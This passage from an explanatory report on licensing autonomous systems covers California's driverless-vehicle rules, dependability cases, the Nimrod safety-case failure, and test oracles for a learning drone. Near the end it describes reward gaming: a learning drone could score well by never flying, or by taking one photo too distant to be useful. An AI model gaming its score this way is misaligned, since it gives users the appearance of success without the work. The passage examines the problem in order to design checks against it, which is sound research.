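The application requires an updated safety case as well as the extra miles. A maker of light vehicles may drive all of those miles with a test driver on board, so it can add a new district to a driverless service without first testing driverless vehicles there. A truck maker must drive at least 50,000 of its miles in California under a driverless testing permit, within the domain it intends to use.

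These rules resemble IDA's staged license, but they are weaker in several places. A manufacturer could raise a vehicle's top speed from 35 to 50 miles per hour without triggering the speed rule, although the braking distance would roughly double. The mileage minimums also don't guarantee experience with rare combinations of conditions. If fog and construction zones each occur on 1 percent of miles, independently of each other, a vehicle covering 50,000 miles will drive about 500 in fog but about 5 in foggy construction zones.

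Software changes are not among the seven either. Manufacturers must certify that they will provide updates when necessary, and vehicles that customers own or lease may not drive themselves until the available updates are installed, but the manufacturer validates those updates. The DMV can suspend a permit if a manufacturer deploys autonomous functions that it never disclosed, and it can restrict where, when or how many vehicles operate. Even so, a vehicle that learned in service could drive differently every month, on the same roads and at the same hours, without any of the seven changes. A deployment permit also has no expiry date that would force a new examination. California therefore limits the context in which vehicles operate, but it has not solved the problem of a system whose driving changes.

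The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion over deployment permits. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements set by the state's Public Utilities Commission. In May 2026, Covington reported that the California Teamsters union had promised legal action and that some state and federal politicians wanted to overturn the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the rules as in force, with the emergency-response provisions in effect since July 1, 2026.

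### How far the driver's-license analogy holds

Like the license that IDA proposes, a driver's license covers only certain vehicles and purposes. Tate and colleagues note that the evidence for granting a driver's license may include the applicant's age, an accredited course, a road test and any earlier license history. The road test can be short because the examiner already assumes so much about the applicant. Someone who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will also brake for one in a green coat. An adult expects a child to run after a ball, remembers the cyclist who has just gone behind a van, and wants to get home alive. The age requirement also stands in for years of experience with people and moving objects.

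An examiner can't safely assume any of this about a machine. A vision system might recognize pedestrians in thousands of pictures and miss one who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard. A drone might avoid every tree on a test course only because those trees are dark against a pale sky. In both cases the examiner would see correct behavior and could easily overestimate how widely the system would behave correctly.

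The Department of Defense guidebook recommends comparing autonomous systems with standards for human operators, where suitable ones exist, but warns that these standards may not be relevant and may be hard to adapt to new kinds of ability. Exams for human operators also concentrate on skills that some candidates lack, such as parallel parking or landing in a crosswind. They rarely test abilities that nearly every candidate has, although a machine's most surprising failures may be in those abilities.

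Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, has worked on adapting human licensing examinations to certify autonomous systems. Drivers take eyesight and knowledge tests as well as a road test, and all three could be adapted for the drone. An eyesight test could measure how far away it detects a thin pole against a low sun. A knowledge test could give its planner hundreds of maps and check that it never plots a route through a closed area. A practical test could then check whether perception and planning work together in flight. The examination would also have to cover many things that no examiner would think to test in a person.

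Testers can also examine machines in ways they can't examine human applicants. They can run a drone's software through the same simulated approach 10,000 times with small changes in light and wind, and they can test many copies at once. This repetition makes up for some of the missing common ground, but only in situations that someone thought to simulate. If the simulator contains no overhead wires, more runs won't show whether the drone can detect them.

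Testers can also examine a system's internal reasoning. Tate argues that they must assess this as well as performance, and gives the example of a system that hits a tree. The system may not have seen the tree, may not have recognized it as a tree, or may not have understood that trees are solid. It may have planned the wrong path, or it may have hit the tree deliberately to avoid something worse. Each explanation calls for a different remedy and suggests different failures elsewhere. Tate argues that if the instruments show that a system consistently acts for the right reasons, a certifying body can have confidence in it even in untested situations.

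Tate describes what the instruments should show but does not demonstrate them on a working system. The instruments are easiest to build when perception, recognition and planning are separate modules whose outputs engineers can read. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain no identifiable signal for "tree". The planner in the ridge example would be easy to inspect because it stores one energy estimate for each side. A tester could compare the two estimates with the flight log and find that a single gust had led the drone to avoid the left side. An examiner who only watched the drone fly safely past on the right would not discover this.

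## The argument from evidence to permission

Before a particular drone is licensed to fly a particular mission, someone has to explain why the flight logs, test results and readings from inside its planner justify letting it fly. Tate and colleagues want developers to write this explanation as a dependability case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Dependability covers safety, security, reliability and mission performance, so a license would usually need several cases. A safety case, like the one California requires for driverless vehicles, covers only safety. An assurance case is more general and can cover other critical properties, such as security.

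People easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. "The drone flew 200 hours without a collision" is evidence, and "the drone will not hit obstacles" is a claim. To support the claim with this evidence, the developer also has to show that the drone spent much of those 200 hours near obstacles, that the obstacles resembled the ones it will meet in service, and that the drone in service will behave like the one in the test. A reviewer can check these steps only if someone writes them down.

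### A case for one claim about the drone

To get permission to fly the drone among obstacles in light wind, its developer might claim that in daylight, with wind below 5 meters per second, it will not hit a tree, building or utility pole. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US study of how to justify trust in critical software, recommends that claims also include a level of dependability, preferably as a number. The level can differ between types of failure. In the study's example, a railway might tolerate a false "stop" signal, which only causes delay, once every 10,000 hours, but a false "go" signal, which could kill people, only once every 100 million hours. The drone's developer might claim less than one collision per 10,000 flight hours, and that figure would determine how much testing the claim needs.

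The developer can then break the claim into four smaller ones:

| Part | What the developer has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone reports every obstacle at least 60 meters ahead, and places it within 3 meters of its true position | Flights toward poles, walls and trees in different light |
| Planning | Every planned path stays at least 10 meters from every reported obstacle | A mathematical proof, and checks on thousands of simulated maps |
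| Control | The drone stays within 2 meters of its planned path | Flights in measured wind |
| Fallback | If the drone is heading for an obstacle 35 meters ahead, it brakes and stops within 30 meters | Braking tests at full speed |

The planner leaves 10 meters between the drone's path and the obstacle. The obstacle may be up to 3 meters closer than estimated, and the drone may stray up to 2 meters toward it, so at least 5 meters remain. The fallback is there in case one of the first three parts fails.

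Tests of detection and control would miss two of Tate's reasons why a system might hit a tree: it misunderstood what it had seen, or it hit the tree deliberately. The planning claim rules them out only if the proof covers every type of obstacle and every combination of goals the planner might have.

A drone that never took off would also satisfy the collision claim, so the developer needs another case to show that the drone gets its photographs. Tate and colleagues mention a result from theoretical computer science that any dependability claim can be split into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen.

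### One assumption that defeats all four parts

The argument depends on at least five assumptions:

- Every obstacle is at least 5 centimeters wide, the narrowest size in the detection tests.
- Obstacles do not move.
- The wind along the route is no stronger than the wind the crew measured at takeoff.
- Learning in service does not reduce the planner's 10-meter margin.
- The fallback still works when another part has failed.

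If the wind is stronger than the crew measured, the drone may stray more than 2 meters, but it still detects the tree and can brake. If a crane swings across the route, the planned path is wrong, but the fallback may still stop the drone in time. In both cases the argument no longer holds, although the drone may avoid a crash.

The assumption about width is more dangerous. Utility poles usually carry wires, which may be only 1 centimeter thick. If the detector does not report a wire, the planner may choose a path straight through it, and the controller will follow that path accurately. The fallback uses the same detector, so it would not brake. If the assumption is false, the claim fails even though every test result is correct. The assumption is most likely to be false near utility poles, which the claim includes. The developer could add a sensor that detects wires, or the authority could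 ban flights near power lines.

The National Research Council attributes many software failures to a gap between a specification, which describes what software does with its inputs and outputs, and a requirement, which describes what users need in the physical world. Assumptions about the environment have to connect the two. The Council gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the landing gear on both sides was compressed, because its designers assumed this would show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification, and the official accident report noted its deficiencies but blamed the crew for not aborting the landing.

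### Evidence about how a system was built, and about what it does

Process-based evidence concerns how people developed a system, for example whether qualified engineers reviewed every change to the code. Product-based evidence concerns the system itself, including proofs about its software and test results. A record of careful reviews gives some reason to expect that a detector works well, but only product-based evidence can show the distance at which it can detect a pole.

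The National Research Council warns against relying heavily on process as evidence that software is dependable. The avionics standard DO-178, for example, requires the most critical software to pass demanding tests that exercise the individual conditions behind each decision in the code. Some producers follow the standard and then claim the required dependability without direct evidence that the product has it. The council cites research showing that even these tests can miss a class of bugs that automated analysis of the code finds easily. It also says there is no scientific basis for claiming fewer than one failure per billion hours on the grounds that a developer followed the prescribed steps.

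A case still needs some process-based evidence, above all to show that the software in the field is the software that testers examined. Version numbers and installation records can show this for ordinary software, but they are not enough for a drone that learns in service. Either the argument must hold for every value the drone's parameters could reach, or someone must update the case as the drone learns.

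Besides the five types of evidence that Tate and colleagues list for a license, they suggest that a developer's record and earlier uses of a module might count. For the drone, the evidence could look like this:

| Type of evidence | Example | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No planned path comes within 10 meters of a reported obstacle | The proof does not cover unreported obstacles |
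| Test performance | The drone made 500 approaches to poles without a collision | The test poles may be unusually easy to see |
| Comparison with predicted and ideal behavior | Actual paths match the predicted ones to within 2 meters | Someone first has to define ideal behavior |
| Earlier certification of a related claim | An authority has certified that the detector finds buildings | The certificate may assume a slower aircraft |
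| Operating history | Crews flew for a year in similar terrain without a collision | Crews may have avoided the hardest routes |
| Developer's record | The company's earlier drones had few software faults | A good team can still make a serious mistake |
| Earlier use of a module | The same planner worked well on another drone | The new drone may turn more slowly |

Operating history can be especially persuasive because it comes from real use. But the National Research Council notes that even several years of use by millions of people may not reach every internal state of a complex program. A change of surroundings can also make the history irrelevant. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, its assumptions about operating conditions no longer held and the system failed catastrophically.

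### Why approved parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the drone's detector and planner come from different suppliers, and each has passed its tests and has a certificate. The detector can detect any pole 60 meters away, but it takes two seconds to rule out a false alarm. The planner can steer around any obstacle reported to it at least 40 meters ahead.

At 15 meters per second, the drone covers 30 meters while the detector is confirming the pole. When the planner receives the detection, the pole is only 30 meters away, 10 meters less than the planner needs. Both modules have met their specifications. At 10 meters per second, the drone would cover only 20 meters during the delay, leaving the 40 meters the planner needs. An authority could license the combination at 10 meters per second but not at 15, even though neither certificate mentions speed.

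Engineers can look for such mismatches by writing a contract for each module, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. A contract records what the module assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its output if those assumptions hold. The planner's contract would assume a warning at 40 meters, and the detector's would guarantee one at 60 meters minus the distance flown in two seconds. Comparing the two contracts would reveal the problem before anyone flew the drone. Zheng and colleagues emphasize that writing a contract does not prove that a module meets it, and they list the composition of evidence among the open problems.

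Contracts help only with interactions that someone has thought of. The National Research Council describes a car in which the air bags went off if the driver pressed the brake while the radio was on and a rear window was moving. Engineers found the fault by simulating the electronic design, so the manufacturer did not have to recall any cars. A separate contract for the radio would probably not have mentioned the air bags. In *Sufficient Evidence?*, a set of slides on the council's study, the computer scientist John Rushby adds that an argument about a whole system may not divide along the same lines as the system's parts.

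To check how modules interact, testers also need to see inside them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, recommends that testers get rights to a system's decision software and data. It reports that proprietary restrictions have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers.

An assessor's confidence in the whole system can also differ from her confidence in its parts. Suppose she is 95 percent confident in each of the claims about detection, planning and control, and her doubts about them are unrelated. Her confidence that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The fallback can make up for some of this doubt. If the first three parts let the drone head for an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and the fallback fails once in 100 attempts, the drone will collide once in 100,000 encounters. But this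 calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Wires make both the detector and the fallback fail, so the fallback gives no protection against them.

### From the 2007 study to current practice

The practice is older than the National Research Council's study. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave them a clearer theory in the 1990s. The researchers drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of how people support claims in everyday reasoning, where strict proof is rarely possible. They also developed two ways of diagramming an argument, Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Argument Evidence.

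The National Research Council extended this approach from safety to dependability in general. It held that software should be considered undependable until the developer proves otherwise. Developers could choose their own methods, provided that an independent party could assess the result. The council also warned that developers usually can't produce a convincing case after they have finished a system, unless they spend a great deal. They have to design the system so that a few small, simple components guarantee each critical property. On the drone, a small program that checks every path for the 10-meter margin would be much easier to justify than the whole planner.

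Tate and colleagues cite the 2007 recommendation as a precedent for licensing autonomous systems. Outside defense, *A Dependability Case Language for a Radiation Therapy System* (2015) describes a University of Washington project that used dependability cases to connect design, testing, proof and review in a single argument about a radiotherapy machine. The 2007 study also used radiotherapy as an example. A dependability case for radiotherapy has to support a claim about the dose a patient receives, and showing that the software is correct is only part of that argument.

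SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies Toulmin's ideas to systems that learn. SERC, the Systems Engineering Research Center, is a research network that works for the Department of Defense. In Toulmin's terms, a warrant is the reason evidence supports a claim, and a rebuttal is a reason it might not. If a drone avoids every pole in a simulator, the warrant for trusting the result might be that the simulator's images resemble real ones. A rebuttal might be that the simulator never shows the glare of a low sun.

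The SERC method attaches a list of critical questions to each common type of warrant, including those that rely on trust in an expert or a reputable company. It also assigns a probability that each warrant is apt, meaning suitable as a basis for a conclusion in the present situation. SERC demonstrates this with a case in which an expert distrusts a simulation and disagrees with its result, and calculates how much a physical test would be worth.

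Here is the calculation for the drone, using invented numbers. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the simulator is realistic enough. If it is, she is 99 percent confident that the drone avoids poles, and if it isn't, she is 60 percent confident. Her overall confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 87 percent. If the authority requires 95 percent, the drone fails for now. A flight test that settled whether the simulator was realistic would have a 70 percent chance of raising her confidence to 99 percent, so it might well be worth running. The method makes the disagreement explicit and identifies a test that could resolve it. But the 70 percent is still somebody's judgment, and the precise arithmetic could make the answer look more certain than it is.

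*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same basic structure for US defense AI. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who work for the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the nonprofit MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, want every program to defend a single top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The defined scope plays the same role as the limits in IDA's license. The claim is demanding for a learning drone because "throughout its life" covers planners that do not exist yet.

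The framework has three phases, in which the program prepares for assurance, establishes it and maintains it. A written plan describes how the program will carry out each phase. Kapusta and colleagues treat learning in service as a form of internal drift and call for further checks at intervals or after particular events. They also explain why separate approvals can miss a danger. A cybersecurity team might test a robot for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an adversary could use a printed pattern to fool the robot's vision and cause an unsafe maneuver. Reviewers are more likely to notice this gap in a single assurance case, provided that somebody includes the question. Kapusta and colleagues leave templates and examples to future work, so the framework is not yet a tested procedure.

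### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish."

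The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated this operating history, one of IDA's types of evidence, as the conclusion. There was also contrary evidence from November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* says this should have been a "wake up call". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

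Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem goes beyond careless work. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines how regulators use safety cases, and she summarized her objections in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a drone is safe will notice the 500 successful approaches and may never think about wires. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias, and that regulators can't realistically have the expertise to judge a different argument for each system. She prefers rules drawn from past accidents.

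Rules would avoid some of these problems. For example, a regulator could require two different types of obstacle sensor on every drone, and no developer could argue its way out of it. But rules drawn from past accidents work best where many similar accidents have happened, and machines that change their own behavior have much less history to learn from. People can also follow rules mechanically. In the same *Next Accident Awaits* discussion, an engineer who had worked on a railway safety case agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias but argued that it affects every regulatory system. His team had found the case useful for communicating with the rail authority and for keeping track of hazards over three years as staff came and went.

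Leveson also wrote that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response from the consultancy Noetic Group, calls this a "bold statement". A high accident rate alone could not settle whether safety cases work, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation. A useful comparison would separate the effect of the regulation from the danger of the work.

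### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that his review had proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", and listed faults such as excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operate the aircraft. In *Nimrod Review*, an official statement, he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly says that a good case has to examine why a system might be unsafe as well as why it might be safe.

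One way to do this is to include counter-arguments. The authority could pay someone to write the strongest possible case that the drone will hit something, and require the developer to respond to every point. The critic might raise wires, glass walls, low sun or a dirty lens. The developer could answer each objection with new evidence, a design change or a narrower license. Any objection not adequately answered would stay in the file as a known risk, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept it. If someone had done this for the Nimrod, they could have asked whether 30 years without a catastrophic fire showed that the design was sound, or only that fuel had not yet leaked onto a hot surface where it could start one.

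Independent review can check the developer's assumptions, but it can also fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the inquiry held partly responsible for the case's failure. Reviewers need enough time, expertise and access to the evidence, and they should not lose future work for giving an unwelcome answer. The National Research Council suggests as a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as constructing it. That limit is a good reason to keep cases short and clear, but a reviewer looking for missing hazards has to go beyond the document, which may cost more.

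There is little empirical evidence that any of this makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, judged in 2020 that the evidence for their value was "poor". The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They stress that this doesn't show that safety cases fail, since few other safety methods have better evidence. Counter-arguments and independent review are reasonable precautions, but nobody has established their effect on accidents. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

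A full comparison would require developing the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, and Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay for that. Researchers could run a smaller experiment by planting ten known flaws in the drone's safety case, including the one about wires. They could ask half of a group of reviewers to check whether the case was convincing and the other half to prove it wrong, then count the flaws each half found. This would show whether reviewers find more flaws when they are asked to prove a case wrong, but not how many accidents either kind of review prevents.

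## Scoring behavior when there is no single right answer

A comparison between actual and ideal behavior can support a license only if someone has defined ideal behavior. For ordinary software, testers often do this by listing the expected output for each input and counting any other output as a failure. For the drone that flew left of a ridge in March, the list might require flying left of that ridge in light wind. Once the planner had learned to fly right of it, testers using the list would have to fail the drone, even if the right side had become the better route. They would also have to pass a drone that kept left after someone had built a mast there. The list would have no entry for a valley that nobody has surveyed.

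A longer list would have the same problem, because it would still give one acceptable answer for each situation, and a planner usually has many. In their companion volume, Tate and colleagues write that designers of a remote-controlled vehicle can specify what it should do in response to each command, while designers of an autonomous vehicle specify how it should work out a response. Testers then have to check both that the code carries out the planning method correctly and that the method finds good routes.

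Tate and colleagues propose grading such systems with a normative oracle. In software testing, an oracle is any means of determining whether a program has behaved correctly. A simple example is an assertion, a check in the code that halts the program if a value goes outside certain bounds. A normative oracle extends the idea to the behavior of a whole system. It consists of a standard for good and bad behavior, a method for comparing the system's behavior with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. Tate and colleagues compare these to an answer key, a grader and a score. The standard doesn't have to specify the best behavior in advance. For example, choosing a vehicle's path through rough ground is difficult, but anyone can see afterward if the vehicle got stuck.

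### An oracle for the drone

This oracle scores a completed flight whose task was to photograph a courtyard. The clearance limit of 5 meters is the distance left in the collision argument after allowing for detection and control errors. The other numbers are invented.

```
score_flight(flight):

    # Hard limits: a single violation fails the flight
    if flight.smallest_clearance < 5 meters:    return FAIL
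    if flight.battery_at_landing < 20 percent:  return FAIL
    if flight.left_approved_area:               return FAIL

    # Preferences: each runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best)
    coverage = share of the courtyard in the photographs
    time     = (20 - flight.minutes) / 10,     kept between 0 and 1
    energy   = (80 - flight.watt_hours) / 40,  kept between 0 and 1

    return 100 × (0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × time + 0.2 × energy)
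```

Suppose the drone flies to the same courtyard twice, by different routes, and stays inside the approved area both times:

| | Left of the ridge | Right of the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance | 6 meters | 14 meters |
| Battery at landing | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Courtyard photographed | 80 percent | 100 percent |
| Flight time | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Energy used | 60 watt-hours | 70 watt-hours |
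| Score | 74 | 70 |

Both routes pass. The left one scores slightly higher because it saves time and energy, although it misses a fifth of the courtyard. If the users cared mostly about the photographs and gave coverage a weight of 0.8 and time and energy 0.1 each, the left route would score 77 and the right 87.5. Someone has to choose these weights, which can't be derived from flight data.

Unlike the preferences, the hard limits can't be traded off. If the left route had come within 4.9 meters of a tree, the flight would have failed, however good the photographs were. If clearance had been a preference instead, a fast flight could have made up for a near miss. But this oracle gives no credit for keeping 14 meters away instead of 6, so a designer who wanted the drone to be more cautious than the minimum would have to add a preference for extra clearance.

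Tate and colleagues want oracles for the parts of a system as well as for whole missions. Engineers already check low-level behavior, such as the voltage on a circuit, and testers check high-level results, such as a safe landing, but few programs check the behavior in between. A driverless car may obey every traffic law and still hesitate too long at a stop sign, choose routes with too many left turns at busy times, or brake in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Tate and colleagues expect oracles for this middle level to be the hardest to write and the most useful for licensing. For the drone, one might count how often the planner reverses a decision within ten seconds. A planner that often reverses its decisions could still score well over open ground but run out of room among trees.

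### From requirements to rules

An oracle's standard has to come from what users want, which they usually express in ordinary language. Using a self-driving truck as an example, Tate and colleagues sort requirements into measures of performance, which the truck passes or fails; measures of effectiveness, which grade how well it does; and measures of suitability, which describe the conditions in which it should operate. The hard limits in the drone's oracle correspond to measures of performance, and the preferences correspond to measures of effectiveness. For example, a delivery drone that searches at random may eventually find the right house, so it would pass on performance but score badly on effectiveness.

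Their sample requirements show how much meaning can disappear on the way from a sentence to a rule:

| Requirement | Proposed rule | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at red lights | The brakes stop the truck within *n* meters of the light or its road marking | Someone has to choose *n* |
| Follow local traffic laws | None given | Somebody has to turn every relevant law into a test |
| Arrive on time | Predicted arrival time minus actual arrival time | Arriving hours early gives the best result |
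| Operate only without flat tires | Each tire has a pressure of 50 to 60 psi | A tire at 61 psi fails but is not flat |

Another weakness of the punctuality rule is that the truck can improve its result by predicting a late arrival if its own planner makes the prediction.

Tate and colleagues then break the requirements down by component. In their illustrative example, the detector must find more than 99.999 percent of stop signs at 50 meters. Another component must report the sign's position from 50 meters away, but its stated requirements assume that detection works only at 40. The mismatch does no harm while the detector performs as specified, but an engineer could later install a detector that works only at 40 meters, find that it meets the second component's requirement, and lose the 50-meter report.

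Requirements can also go out of date. One sample rule lets the truck continue from a stop sign only if traffic that stopped earlier has moved on. In the same example, Tate and colleagues say the truck must adapt to differences such as those between drivers in Rome and drivers in Columbus. A truck that follows the rule exactly might wait a long time at a junction where local drivers expect it to go first. Its designers could let it learn the local custom, but the oracle would then need a standard that allows for different customs and still fails the truck for pulling out in front of a moving car.

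Tate and colleagues acknowledge that programs rarely state requirements precisely enough for software to generate oracles from them, but writing the oracle early would at least expose the gaps. For example, a sponsor who asks for "prompt" photographs may not consider whether 12 minutes is prompt until an engineer needs a number for the oracle.

### One test in a model, a testbed and the air

IDA's test framework has three parts. The normative model is a collection of oracles, written as executable code where possible. The embedded software testbed runs the system's actual code in a virtual or partly virtual environment. The physical system runs the same code in the real world.

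In a hypothetical test, the drone approaches the courtyard in a wind of 4 meters per second and finds a pole 60 meters ahead.

The normative model takes a description of this situation and outputs what a good drone would do: turn before it is too close to the pole, clear it by at least 5 meters, take the photographs and return with at least 20 percent of its battery left. It doesn't specify whether the drone should turn left or right. It also doesn't calculate how the rotors respond to wind, because it models only behavior and the testbed handles the physics.

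At first the drone's pole detector may not be finished. In the testbed, the normative model can stand in for it and report the pole at 60 meters, as an ideal detector would. The real planner steers around the pole and the flight scores well. Engineers then install the real detector, whose two-second delay leaves the planner too little warning at 15 meters per second, and the score drops. Since only the detector changed, the engineers know to look there for the cause. They lower the speed to 10 meters per second and run the test again.

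People can also take part in a test, one as the operator and another as an adversary who parks a truck where the drone plans to land. The oracle then has to cover teamwork, such as whether the drone reports a blocked landing site promptly without interrupting the operator over trivial changes. Tate and colleagues expect such oracles to be most complicated when people and machines share the work closely, because pure remote control and nearly full autonomy both involve less interaction.

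Finally, testers put the same code in a real drone and fly it toward a real pole. They measure the clearance with instruments on the ground and score the flight with the same rules. If the testbed predicted a clearance of 9 meters and the measured clearance is 6, the flight passes because both are above the limit. But the 3-meter difference suggests an error in the simulated wind, the simulated drone or the measurements.

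To test a drone that learns, Tate and colleagues would repeat the sequence with parameters saved at different stages of its experience. They want the normative model to set appropriate expectations for a novice, an intermediate and an experienced system. The flight time that earns full marks could become shorter with experience. But there is no good reason to loosen the clearance limit for a novice, since hitting a tree does the same damage however experienced the drone is.

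Because simulated flights cost little, software can also search for the ones most worth repeating in the air. Haugh and colleagues describe a prototype called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which places autonomy software in a virtual environment and looks for conditions where it performs badly or where small changes in input make a large difference. Testers give those conditions priority in physical tests, then use the results to improve the simulation. The search needs an oracle to identify which of thousands of flights went badly, and people who understand the mission to judge which weaknesses matter. Haugh and colleagues point out that users can accept a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below –40°C.

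### Lucky successes

A good score doesn't prove that the drone made a good decision. Suppose the detector misses the pole and the planner chooses a route 3 meters from it. A gust then pushes the drone 4 meters farther from the pole, so it passes at 7 meters, gets its photographs and scores 74, but the next gust might push it toward the pole.

To catch this, testers need what Haugh and colleagues call cognitive instrumentation, which means measuring the internal states of the software that makes decisions. They divide the work of that software into perception, reasoning and selection of a course of action. A log of the lucky flight might contain:

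| Stage | What testers record | The lucky flight |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each reported obstacle, its position and the detector's confidence | No pole reported |
| Reasoning | The predicted path and clearance for each possible route | At least 25 meters of clearance on the direct route |
| Selection | The routes considered, their estimated costs and the one chosen | The direct route, because it cost least |

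The reasoning and selection would have been sensible if there had been no pole, so the fault lies in perception. Testers would also keep the camera images and the parameters in use at the time, so that they could find out whether the detector had a coding error, used an unsuitable method or had learned from bad data.

Recording decisions also reveals faults sooner. Say the detector fails to detect the pole on one approach in ten, and the drone still avoids it by luck in four out of five of those cases. The drone then hits the pole on one approach in 50. Over 20 independent test approaches, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, while the chance that the log shows at least one detection failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A team that looked only at collisions would probably miss the fault.

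Not everyone agrees that testers should examine the mechanism behind a system's autonomy. Tate and colleagues discuss 2009 work by Cu Nguyen and colleagues, who used a test method modeled on natural selection and aimed to evaluate only how autonomous software performs. This approach works even when a supplier won't reveal the code, but Tate and colleagues want testers to assess both performance and mechanism. The example of the pole supports them, at least when test flights are few and some failures are not penalized.

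Oracles can score the learning process too. Tate and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning algorithm's numerical weights, which should settle over time. If they keep oscillating, an oracle would score the system as undependable, even if its choices so far had been reasonable. This rule needs careful interpretation. A drone that flew alternately over fields and valleys would keep revising its crosswind setting because the best value differs between them. A learner can also settle on the wrong answer, as the planner in the ridge example did after a single gust. That planner would have passed a test for convergence.

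Designers can have a system report its own reasons, but those reports don't replace measurement. Haugh and colleagues note that testers would also have to verify the reporting software, which means examining what happens inside the machine. A full record of a neural network's internal values is too large for anyone to understand, and a small sample may not explain anything. Developers looking for a fault also need a different explanation than an operator who wants to know whether the drone will get through the next valley. Haugh and colleagues mention image software that had supposedly learned to tell American from Russian military equipment but was responding to the pictures' brightness, which scores on similar pictures would not have revealed.

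### Flaws in the score

An oracle can contain the same mistakes as the system it judges. If it takes obstacle positions from the drone's own map, it will miss any pole that the detector missed. In the lucky flight, it would have reported a clearance of at least 20 meters instead of 7. The measurements therefore have to come from another source, such as a survey of the test range. Independent measurements don't help if the people who wrote the standard share the designers' assumptions. Engineers who have forgotten about overhead wires will write an oracle with no rule about them, so someone from outside the design team should help write it.

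A learning system may also find ways to score well without doing what its users want. The drone's oracle has such a loophole. A drone that never takes off scores 50, because although it photographs nothing, it uses no energy or time, keeps its distance from every tree and still has a full battery at the end. A drone that flies in bad weather, photographs 40 percent of the courtyard and returns after 18 minutes with 76 watt-hours used scores only 28. If the planner learned from these scores, it would learn to stay on the ground on difficult days.

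To close the loophole, the designers could fail any flight that photographs less than 60 percent of the courtyard, but the planner might then learn to climb until the whole courtyard fits in one picture, too distant for anyone to recognize a vehicle. They could add a rule on image detail, and perhaps another after that, but a better precaution is to keep the oracle separate from the score the planner learns from. If the two use different measurements, a trick that raises the planner's score is less likely to make the oracle pass a bad flight. Experts could also look at a sample of the photographs. Tate and colleagues expect some oracles to depend permanently on human judgment. People are slower and less consistent than code, but they can notice that a picture is useless for a reason nobody wrote down.

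A complex system might need hundreds of oracles, so Tate and colleagues call for research on generating them automatically. Software could derive them from formal requirements or learn them from flights that experts have graded. Either kind of oracle can pass a bad flight or fail a good one. If experts have graded 1,000 flights and found 20 unsafe, a learned oracle might pass 2 of the unsafe flights (10 percent) and fail 49 of the safe ones (5 percent). It would then agree with the experts on 94.9 percent of flights. An oracle that passed every flight would agree with them on 98 percent while missing all 20 unsafe ones. Anyone who proposes a learned oracle should therefore report both error rates, measured on flights not used to train it. These rates may change as the drone learns, because its new behavior may not resemble the flights the experts graded.

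### Testing the testbed

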